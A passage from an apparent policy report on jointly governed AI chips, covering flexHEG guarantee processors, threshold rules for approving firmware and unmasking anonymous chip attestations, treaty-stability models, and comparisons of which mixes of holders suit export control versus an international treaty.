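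## Proposals for AI chips governed jointly by several states

When the IAEA's Board demanded access in North Korea and Iran, both governments could refuse to let inspectors in. Some researchers have proposed AI chips that would carry out a joint decision themselves, because each chip would accept new rules only if enough governments had signed them. These proposals concern what a chip may compute and do not cover unmasking, but they specify who must agree to what, and much of that applies to opening shares too.

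### A second processor beside the chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called a flexHEG. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned the work. A "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and have access to all the data and instructions passing in either direction. A sealed enclosure would surround both the processor and the chip. If someone tried to break in, the device would erase its secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

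The guarantee processor could prove, for example, that a company had used less than a set amount of computation to train a model, without revealing the exact amount. It could also enforce rules, such as a ban on training very large models that had not passed a safety test. Anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states could have the power to set those rules.

The design keeps a chip's work secret, but not who owns it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, want a register of who owns which chip. Anonymous attestation hides the chip's identity but doesn't show what it computes. A treaty might well need both the design and anonymous attestation.

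### How a chip would count approvals

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program with which a chip could check an update:

1. The chip computes a hash of the new firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the firmware at all.
2. It goes through the signatures that came with the update, and skips any signer who is not on its stored list or whose signature it has already counted.
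3. It checks each remaining signature against the hash, using that signer's public key.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures, and otherwise rejects it.

Suppose the list has five states and k is three. An update passes if the United States, Britain and Japan sign it, but fails if the United States alone signs it three times.

The number of signatures required could depend on the update, with, for example, a supermajority for a whole new system and a smaller majority for adjusting one number within a fixed range. An update could also change the list of signers, which would help when a state joined or left. But three of the five states could use such an update to remove the other two, unless changing the list required more signatures than other updates.

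The power to approve firmware could also undermine an anonymity scheme. A chip encrypts its identity to an opening key, which it would probably get from its firmware. Whoever approves new firmware could replace that key with one whose shares they hold, then unmask every attestation the chip signed afterwards. Dividing the opening shares among five states would therefore achieve little if three of them, or Nvidia alone, could change the firmware.

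### Vetoes, votes and expiry dates

In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each new rule. This makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends. But any approver can veto a rule, so the one least worried about AI decides how strict the rules can be. Adding approvers makes this problem worse and slows every decision, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one seat.

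The alternative is a vote in which k of n votes are enough to pass a rule. According to the paper, major states would probably insist on having enough votes to block a rule alone. Otherwise the other states could, for example, slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. The paper gives the number needed as n − k, but it is n − k + 1, as with opening shares. With ten votes and a threshold of seven, a state would need four.

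Owners could avoid new rules by never installing them, so each update would expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without a valid update would lock. If updates needed every approver's signature, any one approver could then shut down every chip by refusing to sign. The basic arrangement prevents this by letting a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the current rules while negotiations continue. With three approvers, however, two could still refuse an extension until the third met their demands.

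If a single signature were enough to extend a rule, a state could publicly approve a stricter rule and secretly extend the old one for its own data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that it cannot sign two conflicting updates. A similar device could hold an opening share and number every partial decryption. An auditor would then notice a secret opening from a gap in the numbers.

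When their rules expire, chips could also fall back on a permanent set of minimum rights instead of locking, such as the right to run any computation on a small cluster. Petrie and Aarne compare this to a bill of rights. For unmasking, the equivalent might be a limit of 50 openings a year for any one state's chips, which no later vote could raise. But Petrie and Aarne warn that, because the fallback would be permanent, nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

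### Disabling a chip and unmasking it

Chips could also need a regularly renewed licence to keep running. In one version that Aarne and Petrie describe, a signature from any one of several major states renews the licence, so a chip stops only if all of them refuse. If the same rule applied to unmasking, any one of those states could unmask a chip without the others' agreement.

| | Licence from any 1 of 5 | Opening by any 1 of 5 | Opening by 5 of 5 |
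|---|---|---|---|
| One state alone can | Keep a chip running | Unmask a chip | Keep a chip anonymous |
| All five must agree to | Disable a chip | Keep a chip anonymous | Unmask a chip |
| Can they undo a mistake? | Yes, with a new licence | No | No |

If a chip stops by mistake, one state can sign a new licence the next day, and the owner loses a day's work. But once a rival learns who supplied a military data centre, the disclosure can't be reversed. That is a reason to require more agreement for unmasking a chip than for briefly shutting it down.

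Any state that can issue licences can keep its own chips running, even if it misuses them. The licence rule would therefore work against a terrorist group that no major state wanted to protect, but not against one of the five states. A 5-of-5 opening rule has the same weakness, because a guilty state could refuse to agree.

Licences for individual chips also require the issuer to identify each chip. Aarne and Petrie mention a lock that reveals less. The chip stops working unless it can verify that it is near an authorised landmark server. The server's owner decides where chips can run but cannot single one out. Such a lock could make smuggled chips useless without unmasking them, but the Commerce Department would not learn which buyer they came from.

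### A veto over repairs, and a veto as leverage

Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that must approve chip updates could secretly find a flaw that frees its own chips from the rules, then refuse to sign the repair, leaving it the only state the rules do not bind. If updates expired and new ones needed its signature, it could also let its rivals' chips lock while its own kept running. They think even the possibility of such a disadvantage could make binding rules unacceptable to key states.

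An anonymity scheme would face a milder version of this problem. A state that had learned to clone chip keys could veto the update that would prevent cloning, and openings would then identify the wrong chips. Repairs could require fewer signatures than other updates, but the approval program receives only a hash and cannot use it to distinguish a repair from a new rule. People would have to decide, and a state that lost the vote could claim that the repair was really a new rule.

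Vetoes can also help weaker states. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each bloc the power to disable much of the others' AI computing power. They do not expect blocs to use this power regularly, but a state that was falling behind could threaten to use it unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. The proposal would require the opposite licence rule, under which a chip runs only if every bloc agrees.

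A veto over unmasking would give a lagging state much less leverage, because the leader's chips would keep running after a refusal. The lagging state could bargain with its share only when the leader wanted to unmask something.

### Would two blocs keep their agreement?

Sceptics object that states would break any such agreement to get ahead in AI. Aarne and Petrie answer with a simple model of two blocs. If both cooperate, the balance of power stays roughly as it is, and each gets a value of 1. If one cheats, the other abandons the agreement as soon as it finds out, and they race. One bloc wins the race unless a catastrophe ruins both. A bloc that loses the race or suffers a catastrophe gets 0.

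A bloc has no reason to cheat as long as

value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × chance of winning after cheating first < 1.

One paper assumes that winning is worth at most 1.5 and that the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 per cent. Multiplying 1.5 by 0.9 gives 1.35, so cheating pays only if the cheater's chance of winning is above 1/1.35, or about 74 per cent. According to the paper, chips that reveal violations quickly would make such good odds very unlikely.

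The 10 per cent is loosely based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. The 1.5 is a judgement about how much states want to dominate each other, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Value of winning | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning above which cheating pays |
|---|---|---|
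| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

The appendix also misstates the risk of catastrophe above which nobody cheats, whatever the odds. It gives this limit as 1 divided by the value of winning, but the formula gives 1 minus that fraction. When winning is worth 1.5, the correct limit is 33 per cent, not 67, so the model is somewhat more favourable to cooperation than the appendix suggests.

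Other simplifications work against cooperation. The paper acknowledges that a state would probably rather lose to human rivals than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74 per cent would fall to 68 per cent.

A bloc that is already ahead may also refuse to join. Under the paper's main values, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning would have an expected payoff of 1.08 from racing and 1 from the agreement. It would join if it put the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent, or if the other bloc offered concessions.

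The model omits the harm a state suffers from being watched, which matters greatly for unmasking. If the fear of exposing military sites reduced the value of cooperation from 1 to 0.9, a state would benefit from cheating when its chance of winning exceeded 67 per cent. Slow unmasking, however, helps the cheater. If the other holders can unmask an undeclared chip within a day, the cheater gains little and its chance of winning stays close to 50 per cent, but if the cheater can block them for six months, its lead may be decisive. A good threshold has to limit both exposure and delay, and finding the right balance with this model would require better numbers.

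Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement would probably be more stable if it only verified compliance than if the chips enforced the rules. A state that finds another cheating under a verification-only agreement can immediately stop complying too, whereas chips that enforce the rules would still restrict it. Unmasking would fit a verification-only agreement, since it reveals a violation to states and leaves the response to them.

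### Trusting a chip that a rival made

All these voting rules depend on chips that count signatures correctly. Aarne and Petrie doubt that states would accept existing commercial designs for long, because companies rush their chips to market and a government may have hidden a weakness in them. They note suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

One remedy is for rival blocs to design the parts together and justify every choice to each other. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every chip would contain both processors and would lock if their outputs differed. Other countries could trust the result if they believed the two blocs were not colluding. By one estimate, doubling the parts might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price.

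This arrangement could also stop one maker from hiding an identifying mark in an anonymous signature, since the other processor would not produce the same mark. But anonymous signatures contain random numbers, so the two processors' signatures would normally differ even if neither contained a hidden mark. The processors would have to generate each random number together.

Even a good design can be sabotaged in the factory. Under the proposal, inspectors from each major bloc would be present at the production sites and would test about one finished device in 1,000 in great detail. If a saboteur altered 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one of them, but with 100 altered devices the chance would be only about 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore more likely to detect a hidden mark placed in a large part of a rival's fleet than weakened keys in a few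 chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification so that a treaty need not depend on the chip alone. The other layers include separate monitoring devices and people such as whistleblowers. A whistleblower might reveal undeclared chips that never sign anything and so could not be found by opening a signature.

### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari rates mechanisms from "currently deployable", such as cloud companies' billing records, to "speculative". Chips that count their own computations, including the flexHEG design, still require research. So do other mechanisms a treaty would need, such as cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model.

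Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and widespread use four more, or five and a half to eight years in all. Few companies can make advanced chips today, so such features could be put into nearly all of them, but Ansari expects production to become less concentrated over roughly the same period. The ratings summarise published work rather than new tests, and reflect the more cautious view where sources disagree.

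Petrie and Aarne hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they estimated that chips with built-in features would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in leading AI development. Modifying the network card, which connects a chip to others, might take only two to four years if it proved easy to fit.

Unmasking requires less of the hardware, because the chip only has to sign a statement and encrypt its identity, not analyze or count its own computations. An unmasking scheme could therefore be ready earlier, though a state that physically holds the chips can still try to extract their keys. Ansari argues that governance hardware needs to make tampering visible rather than impossible, much as IAEA verification does. That standard would suit a treaty that let inspectors examine a sample of chips, but it would be of little use for chips that inspectors could not reach.

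### Who would keep the list of chips

Proposals for an AI treaty often assume that someone knows where the chips are. Ansari describes two of them. Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine limits on computation with licences and chip registries, and Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty with mutual verification.

Aarne and Petrie come closer to saying who would keep records of chip ownership. In their proposal, an international body would create a register of chips, data centres and chip factories, starting with a census based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. Inspectors would visit at random to check that the registered owner still had each device and that nobody had tampered with it. They think a system could work without a register only if, among other conditions, the devices were perfectly tamper-proof, which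 they consider very unlikely at first.

The register could list each chip by name without ending anonymity, because chips could still sign attestations anonymously and only opening a signature would link it to an entry. But the international body would then have the same veto as the keeper of a sales record, and anyone who stole the register would have a list of every member's computing power. Each state could instead keep its own part of the register and give the body only a hash of it, which the body could later use to check whether the state had changed an entry.

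### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI, but they have not publicly discussed sharing control of chips. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that after a summit in Washington that month, the two governments announced they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents.

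Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would use a dialogue there to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but he described no way to check this (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

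Trump also opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips continued (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). The presidents expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

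An incident channel carries only what each side chooses to tell the other, but it could still be useful before an opening. If a landmark server received a genuine signature from a place where China had declared no chips, the United States could first ask China for an explanation.

American, Chinese and other researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published five days after the Shenzhen meeting, examines how to turn goals for AI into concrete claims that each country could check. The researchers discuss verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and how to develop methods both countries would trust. They write that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and contact with the authorities. The paper is good evidence that experts from both countries can work on the problem together,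 but weaker evidence that their governments would accept the results.

Bessent also said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips. If a treaty covered only American-designed chips, over time it would expose more of the United States' data centres and fewer of China's. Chinese chips would have to sign attestations too, and a Chinese company would probably issue their keys. Each country would then have to trust the other's chipmaker not to create undeclared keys or keep copies.

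### The five questions applied to jointly governed chips

The flexHEG voting rules do not let anyone unmask a chip. But the keeper of the register could look up the owner of any chip that identified itself, and enough approvers could change the firmware to make every chip identify itself.

If every approver had to sign a new rule, any one of them could block it. A state with its own chip factories could also go back to making chips without the guarantee processor, although Aarne and Petrie expect this to happen gradually enough for others to react.

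No court or higher authority could force a major state to sign. The smaller states that shared a seat would be easier to pressure, and a company with a vote might have to follow its own government's orders.

Everyone who received an update could see which states had signed it. Proving that a state had not secretly signed another update would be harder. Petrie and Aarne think this would take evidence from every device that contained the state's key. Under an opening scheme, the holders might likewise have to prove that they had not secretly opened anything.

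If an agreement required every approver's signature to change the chips' rules, a state that left would still have to sign its own removal from the list of approvers. If it didn't sign, the other states could extend the old rules but not change them. The chips would need a separate removal rule from the start, perhaps one that let the remaining approvers jointly remove a state that has left after a year's notice.

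## Which mixes of holders suit export control and which suit a treaty

None of the candidates would be safe as the only holder of the power to unmask AI chips. In a mix, one holder's strengths can make up for another's weaknesses, but only if each is free to disagree with the other. The table assumes that each candidate holds one share and that unmasking a chip takes more than one share.

| Holder | Can it identify a chip alone? | How can it block? | Who can compel it? | Who would learn of an opening? | What if it leaves? |
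|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Often, through its monitoring service, copied keys or firmware | Withholds its share or the buyer's name | Its home government | Its staff, perhaps the customer | Chips lose updates |
| Exporting government | Yes, if it can command enough other holders | Does nothing | No foreign government | Its other agencies | Investigations may stop |
| Host state | No, it lacks the sales record | Withholds its share, cuts network links, bars inspectors | Nobody by law, but the exporting state can withhold chips | Ministries, customs, police | The chips stay on its territory |
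| Court | No | Denies the request or takes too long | Nobody in a single case, but legislators can change the law | Court staff | Unlikely unless legislators abolish it |
| Independent trustees | No | Withhold their share | The governments where they live | The trustees who check the order | Others can replace them |
| International agency | No, it needs a declaration or the sales record | Its director or council declines | No single government by law | Possibly every member state | It loses authority over states that quit |

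The table leaves out the holders' motives. As the section on SWIFT bank data described, Europol could refuse American requests but benefited from approving them, and it approved every request in the periods for which figures are public.

No published work appears to compare mixes of holders for the power to unmask chips. The calculations and verdicts below are therefore original. They draw on the earlier cases, and nobody has tried them on a real scheme. The works cited supply particular facts and methods.

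### Five holders, any three of whom can open

Suppose Nvidia, the US Commerce Department, the host state, an international agency and a panel of trustees each hold one share, and any three shares open an attestation. Suppose also that each holder has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing to an improper request. That number is invented, but it lets us compare designs.

If the five decide independently, an improper opening needs at least three of them to go wrong at once:

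- exactly three: 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² = 0.0081
- exactly four: 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045
- all five: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001

The total is 0.00856, or about 0.9 per cent.

The same arithmetic applies to the opposite mistake, in which a proper request fails. If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of not answering, at least three will fail to answer, and so block the request, 0.9 per cent of the time, as before. Raising or lowering the threshold reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other.

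| Shares needed | Improper request succeeds | Proper request fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

These figures assume that the holders decide independently. If US law lets the Commerce Department order Nvidia and the trustees to use their shares, the department can force an opening by itself, and the chance of an improper opening rises from 0.9 to 10 per cent. If the department can command only Nvidia, it still needs one of the other three holders, and the chance is about 2.8 per cent.

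A harder test assumes that the Commerce Department has already decided to misuse its share and that the host state is certain to refuse. The department then needs two of the remaining three holders, and gets them 2.8 per cent of the time. If it can command Nvidia, it needs only the agency or the trustees, and succeeds 19 per cent of the time. If it can command the trustees as well, it always succeeds.

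### Whose share decides

The Banzhaf index measures how often a holder's vote is decisive. Lionel Penrose invented it in 1946, but it is named after John Banzhaf. A holder's count is the number of combinations of the other holders' yes and no votes in which its own yes turns a failed opening into a successful one. The index is that count divided by the sum of all holders' counts.

In the five-holder scheme, a holder is decisive when exactly two of the other four agree. There are six ways to choose those two, so each holder accounts for 6 of the 30 decisive cases, or 1/5.

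If Nvidia always votes with the Commerce Department, the pair has two shares and is decisive when one or two of the other three holders agree, which can happen in six ways. The agency is decisive in only two cases: when the pair agrees and the host state and trustees refuse, or when the pair refuses and the host state and trustees agree. The host state and the trustees are also each decisive in only two cases.

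| | Decisive combinations | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department and Nvidia together | 6 | 1/2 |
| Host state | 2 | 1/6 |
| Agency | 2 | 1/6 |
| Trustees | 2 | 1/6 |

The Commerce Department and Nvidia have a combined index of 2/5 when they act separately. If they act as a bloc, their index rises to 1/2 and every other holder's falls from 1/5 to 1/6, although each holder still has the same number of shares. If the trustees join too, the bloc's index is 1 and the agency's share gives it no power.

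The index treats every combination of votes as equally likely, but in practice holders' votes depend on the request. A host state will rarely help expose its own army, and the Commerce Department will rarely oppose a request it made. The index is therefore useful for comparing designs in advance but not for predicting how often a chip will be unmasked.

It also depends on correctly judging who votes together. Aarne and Petrie note that a state could divide its votes among several independent representatives, but would probably want to make them vote as a bloc.

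### Silence as refusal

Under an opening threshold, an absent holder has the same effect as one who refuses. Decryption needs answers from three of the five holders, so if two are on holiday or have a power cut, the other three must all agree. California and Minnesota have a similar rule for passing laws, as Vermeule points out in *Absolute Voting Rules*. A law there needs a majority of all elected members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. In the US Congress, a law needs only a majority of the members present and voting.

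Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council objects. This rule is hard to copy for unmasking chips, because a chip can't be unmasked until enough holders supply their shares. The holders would have to deposit their shares in advance. For example, each could put its share in a sealed device that responds automatically to an unmasking request after 12 hours unless enough holders have sent signed objections.

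The devices would have to be in several countries, with each device out of reach of the state whose share it contained. A state that kept its own device could unplug it, and its silence would again count as refusal. If all the devices were in one building, anyone who broke in might be able to open every attestation.

The mathematics of depositing shares in advance comes from the control of nuclear weapons. Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, describes a missile battery with 12 officers. In peacetime each officer receives a piece of the launch code, but the 12 pieces are useless even together. If war seems likely, the commander sends one more piece, after which any two officers can launch, even if an enemy later destroys the headquarters.

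Chip holders could similarly deposit their shares in calm times, and the agency could activate them for one attestation after the time for objections had passed. But the agency would then have a veto, because the attestation could not be opened unless the agency's director acted. A treaty would have to make activation automatic or give several people the power to activate the shares.

A holder might also send a false answer instead of none. *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (Simmons, 1990) estimates that it takes about k + s + 1 entries to make sure k holders agreed, correct s false entries and confirm the result. With a threshold of three and one false answer, all five holders would have to respond. A scheme can avoid needing these extra entries by requiring each holder to prove that its partial decryption is correct. The collector then discards any that fail, so a false answer does no more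 harm than a missing one.

### Leaving out the inspected state

Under a treaty, the host state in the five-holder scheme may be the state under inspection. It would then probably refuse, so three of the other four holders would have to agree. Removing its share would not make it easier for inspectors to unmask a chip, because they would still need three of those four. Either way, a proper request would fail 5.2 per cent of the time instead of 0.9 per cent. Lowering the threshold to two of four would cut failures to 0.4 per cent but let 5.2 per cent of improper requests succeed. The treaty's drafters would therefore still have to choose between risking more failed proper requests and risking more successful improper ones.

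If a state holds no share, the holders can keep an unmasking request secret from it, which gives it less time to disconnect other chips or prepare an explanation. But an innocent state without a share can't use one to clear itself quickly.

Exclusion is also awkward to build, because a share works for every attestation under its key and nobody can suspend it for one request. Each state's chips would need their own opening key, with shares for every member except that state. Even separate keys can exclude the wrong state. If someone smuggles a chip from Japan to a secret Chinese site, its attestations still use the key for Japanese chips, so China would hold a share and Japan would not. The other holders would need enough shares to proceed without China. Alternatively, the rules could require a new key whenever a chip legally moved, and treat an old key in a new country as a warning.

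### Requiring a share from each bloc

Rivals in a treaty may each insist that no chip can be unmasked without their agreement. Simmons gives the example of a treaty that requires agreement from two members of a Russian team and two of an American team. A scheme that lets any four holders act could not guarantee this, because all four might be American. The designers can instead split the key into two parts, one for each country, and require both. Each part is then divided among that country's team so that any two members can reconstruct it.

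Somebody also has to create the key, and anyone who does so alone could keep a copy. Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991), in *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, write that having nobody whom all sides trust is close to the norm in international applications. Their solution lets the holders make the key together. With single digits in place of the enormous numbers in a real key, it works like this:

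1. The United States, China and the agency each secretly choose a digit, say 7, 5 and 4.
2. The key is the last digit of the sum. The sum is 16, so the key is 6. Any two of them together still know nothing about it without the third digit.
3. Each holder may split its digit between the others, if it trusts them to act together in its place. China could split its 5 into 2 and 3, and give the 2 to the United States and the 3 to the agency.
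4. The United States and the agency could then jointly work out China's digit, and so the key, but neither could do so alone.

If all three holders split their digits, any two of them can unmask a chip (a 2-of-3 scheme). If China does not split its digit, it keeps a veto. Each state can therefore decide how far to trust the others, and a more cautious state doesn't have to accept the arrangement they prefer.

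The method stops a holder from gaining more power than the others accepted, but not from handing out false pieces. The United States and the agency might believe they could act without China, then discover during a crisis that they couldn't. Ingemarsson and Simmons acknowledge that preventing this takes a further protocol. At a minimum, every coalition meant to be able to open attestations should prove that it can by opening a test one before the treaty takes effect.

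### What a refusal proves

If a state has a veto, a treaty can treat its refusal as evidence of a breach, as Baker and colleagues suggest. This evidence is weaker the more often innocent states refuse.

Suppose inspectors make 1,000 requests, and 100 concern real violations. Guilty states refuse 90 of those 100. Innocent states refuse 30 per cent of the other 900, or 270, because they want to protect military sites or customers. Only a quarter of the 360 refusals come from guilty states. If innocent states refused just 5 per cent of the time, there would be 135 refusals, and two thirds would come from guilty states.

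The treaty can therefore strengthen the presumption of guilt by giving innocent states fewer reasons to refuse. For example, the agency could reveal only whether the chip is on the state's declared list. The agency must also record who refused and who was unreachable, since the decryption fails in the same way in both cases. Even then, one refusal would rarely justify sanctions, but it could justify an inspection of the site or a second request with more evidence.

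### Three mixes for export control

Four scenarios show how a mix behaves when the holders' interests differ:

- **Smuggled chip:** A chip with a licence for Malaysia answers from China.
- **Diversion by the host:** A host government moves licensed chips to a secret site and reports them lost.
- **Mapping:** The exporting state requests openings to learn who supplies a rival's data centres and where they are.
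- **Withdrawal:** A holder stops answering during a crisis.

In each of these mixes, the exporting state and one other holder must both agree.

| Second holder | Smuggled chip | Diversion by the host | Mapping | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | Opens within hours | Opens | Succeeds if the law can compel the chipmaker | The state can order the chipmaker to return |
| Court in the exporting state | Opens within hours or days | Opens | A judge can refuse | Unlikely, unless legislators remove the court's role |
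| Trustee in the host state | Opens if the trustee answers in time | The host can forbid an answer | The trustee can refuse | Openings for that host's chips stop |

The chipmaker is the exporting state's fastest partner, but if the government can compel it, the exporting state has sole control in practice. If each holder would approve 10 per cent of improper requests, an invented figure, two holders deciding independently would let through 1 per cent, while a state that can compel the chipmaker would let through 10 per cent. The exporting state gains almost all the leverage in this mix. Foreign owners lose most, because the chipmaker's share gives them little of the protection it appears to offer. The chipmaker may also lose if suspicious customers buy elsewhere.

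A court makes the second decision more independent, but a proper request would fail 19 per cent of the time instead of 10 if judges also had a 10 per cent chance of refusing or answering too late. A judge on call and a clear standard of evidence should keep the actual failure rate lower. This mix moves some leverage from the government to its own judges. The host state gains no leverage, so it can't shield its own diversion of chips, but an honest owner gets some form of hearing.

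The judge is less useful against mapping than the table may suggest. A judge would probably question a request to unmask 9,600 chips, but a government could map them through many small requests that each looked reasonable. The court would need to see the running total for each country and control lookups in the sales record.

A trustee in the host state gives foreign owners the best protection against mapping, but it also gives the host government a veto whenever its law can silence the trustee. Adding an outside trustee, as in the 2-of-3 scheme from the section on host states, would remove both that veto and the exporting state's. If the holders are independent, each kind of mistake would happen about 2.8 per cent of the time.

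For export control, the best two-holder mix is the exporting state and a court. It can unmask a chip almost as fast as the chipmaker could, it does not depend on the host, and it requires investigators to get approval from a judge whose job is secure. The version with two trustees suits buyers who would otherwise refuse American chips, as long as the outside trustee lives beyond the reach of both governments.

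### Three mixes for a treaty

A treaty has to meet a higher standard than export control. An export regulator who catches a smuggler after one shipment can still stop the next, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects well-resourced violators and calls for verification and enforcement that make violations at least a hundred times harder in some cases. Ansari also predicts that the international community will reject any design that concentrates enforcement authority in a single state, however good the technology is. An American scheme therefore can't be extended to a treaty unchanged.

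The first mix gives one share each to an American bloc, a Chinese bloc and an agency, and all three must agree to unmask a chip. In the second, an agency and four neutral states hold one share each, and any three of them can unmask a chip. In the third, the holders are five member states (the United States, Britain, Japan, China and Russia), and any three of the four not under inspection can unmask a chip.

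| Mix | Smuggled chip | Diversion by the host | Mapping | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blocs and the agency | Opens if the host wants the smuggler caught | The host's bloc blocks it | The rival blocks it | All openings stop |
| Agency and neutral states | Opens | Opens | Fails unless three holders give in | Any three of the remaining four can open |
| Majority without the inspected state | Opens | Opens if three states agree | Succeeds if three allies agree | All three remaining holders must agree |

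**A mix of both blocs and the agency** is the easiest for rivals to accept but the least able to catch their violations. Each bloc can refuse to unmask a chip, whether to protect a military site or to hide a violation. The treaty would rely on the refusal itself, which is weak evidence, and on other methods such as inspections. The two great powers hold the leverage, and smaller states get whatever influence they have through the agency.

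The closest published plan for governing such a treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI much smarter than people. The United States and China would be the first members of its governing council, and the draft also supports each country's own efforts to check on the other. Starting with these two members matches the real distribution of power and lets the agreement change quickly, since few parties must approve. But if both had to approve each unmasking, either could block the unmasking of its own chips.

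**Agency and neutral states.** This mix does best in all four scenarios. As with the original five holders, an improper request succeeds 0.9 per cent of the time if the holders are independent. The great powers would have the least formal control, which is probably why they would resist it. A neutral state that buys its chips from America may be less neutral than it looks. If Washington tried to misuse the scheme and could command two of the four neutral states, it would need only one of the other three holders to agree, and would succeed 27 per cent of the time.

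The great powers would also keep some informal influence. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that international organisations have the legitimacy to inspect, while national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity. The agency would often depend on American or Chinese leads, so each power could pass on leads about its rival and withhold those about its allies. Shared landmark servers would reduce this dependence.

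**A majority without the inspected state** favours the larger alliance, although it sounds neutral. If China is under inspection, the United States, Britain and Japan have the three shares needed to map its data centres, even if Russia objects. If the United States is under inspection, China and Russia can't map its data centres unless Britain or Japan joins them.

A withdrawal can reverse that advantage. If Japan left and the threshold stayed at three, an opening in China would need the United States, Britain and Russia to agree, so Russia would gain a veto. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal had the same effect on votes about access (see the section on international agencies). Lowering the threshold after each departure would prevent this, but a new threshold needs new shares, which the holders would have to prepare before anyone left.

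None of these mixes solves what Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem", in which a government hides some chips and plausibly claims to have lost them. If chips need licences to keep running, the other states could refuse to license the missing ones, which would help restore trust if the loss was genuine.

For a treaty between rivals, the agency with neutral states is the best choice if the great powers will accept it. If they won't, the mix that requires both blocs is a more realistic start. Combining the two by giving military chips a separate key that needs the owner's bloc would reveal which buildings were military, because anyone who checked a signature could see which key it used. Limiting how many openings either side can request each year avoids that problem, though a violator could wait until its rival had used up the quota.

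### Moving a scheme from export control to a treaty

A government might build unmasking for export control and later offer the same chips for use under a treaty, but an opening key made for export control can undermine the treaty. Ansari expects governance to grow from domestic rules to agreements between two states and then to a multilateral treaty, with each layer building on the one before. Nuclear arms control also developed from bilateral to multilateral agreements.

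Suppose the Commerce Department and an American court hold the original two shares of a key, and both are needed to open an attestation. A treaty then gives new shares of the same key to an agency and four neutral states. The two old shares still work together, so the United States can open any attestation without the new holders. It could promise to delete its copies, but nobody can prove that a government has no backup. Ingemarsson and Simmons mention a design by another cryptographer, Meadows, that lets a set number of existing holders vote a new member in. That makes a scheme easier to enlarge, but the first holders still know their old shares.

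Simmons found the same difficulty with the missile battery. By the time an alert ends, the officers have received the activating piece, so the missile must switch to a different launch code. Simmons suggests that the code could change every day or come from a list stored in the missile. Chips likewise need a new opening key, but a stored list would not suit a treaty, because somebody would have to create the future keys before the chips left the factory and might keep copies. It would be safer for the treaty's holders to make a new key together and send its public part to the chips in an update.

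Switching to a new key does not protect old reports. If 10,000 chips each signed one report a day for three years, the Commerce Department could have about 11 million reports that the first two holders can still open. Chips in a data centre often stay there for years, so opening only the reports from the last day before the switch would give an almost current list of the owner's machines.

Short storage periods would help, as would keeping the attestations in the host state. Changing the opening key every month and destroying the old shares would be a stronger safeguard, but only if enough holders actually destroyed them. In a system used only for export control, these precautions would make investigators lose some evidence, because a smuggling case may begin two years after the chip moved, when the relevant reports are no longer available.

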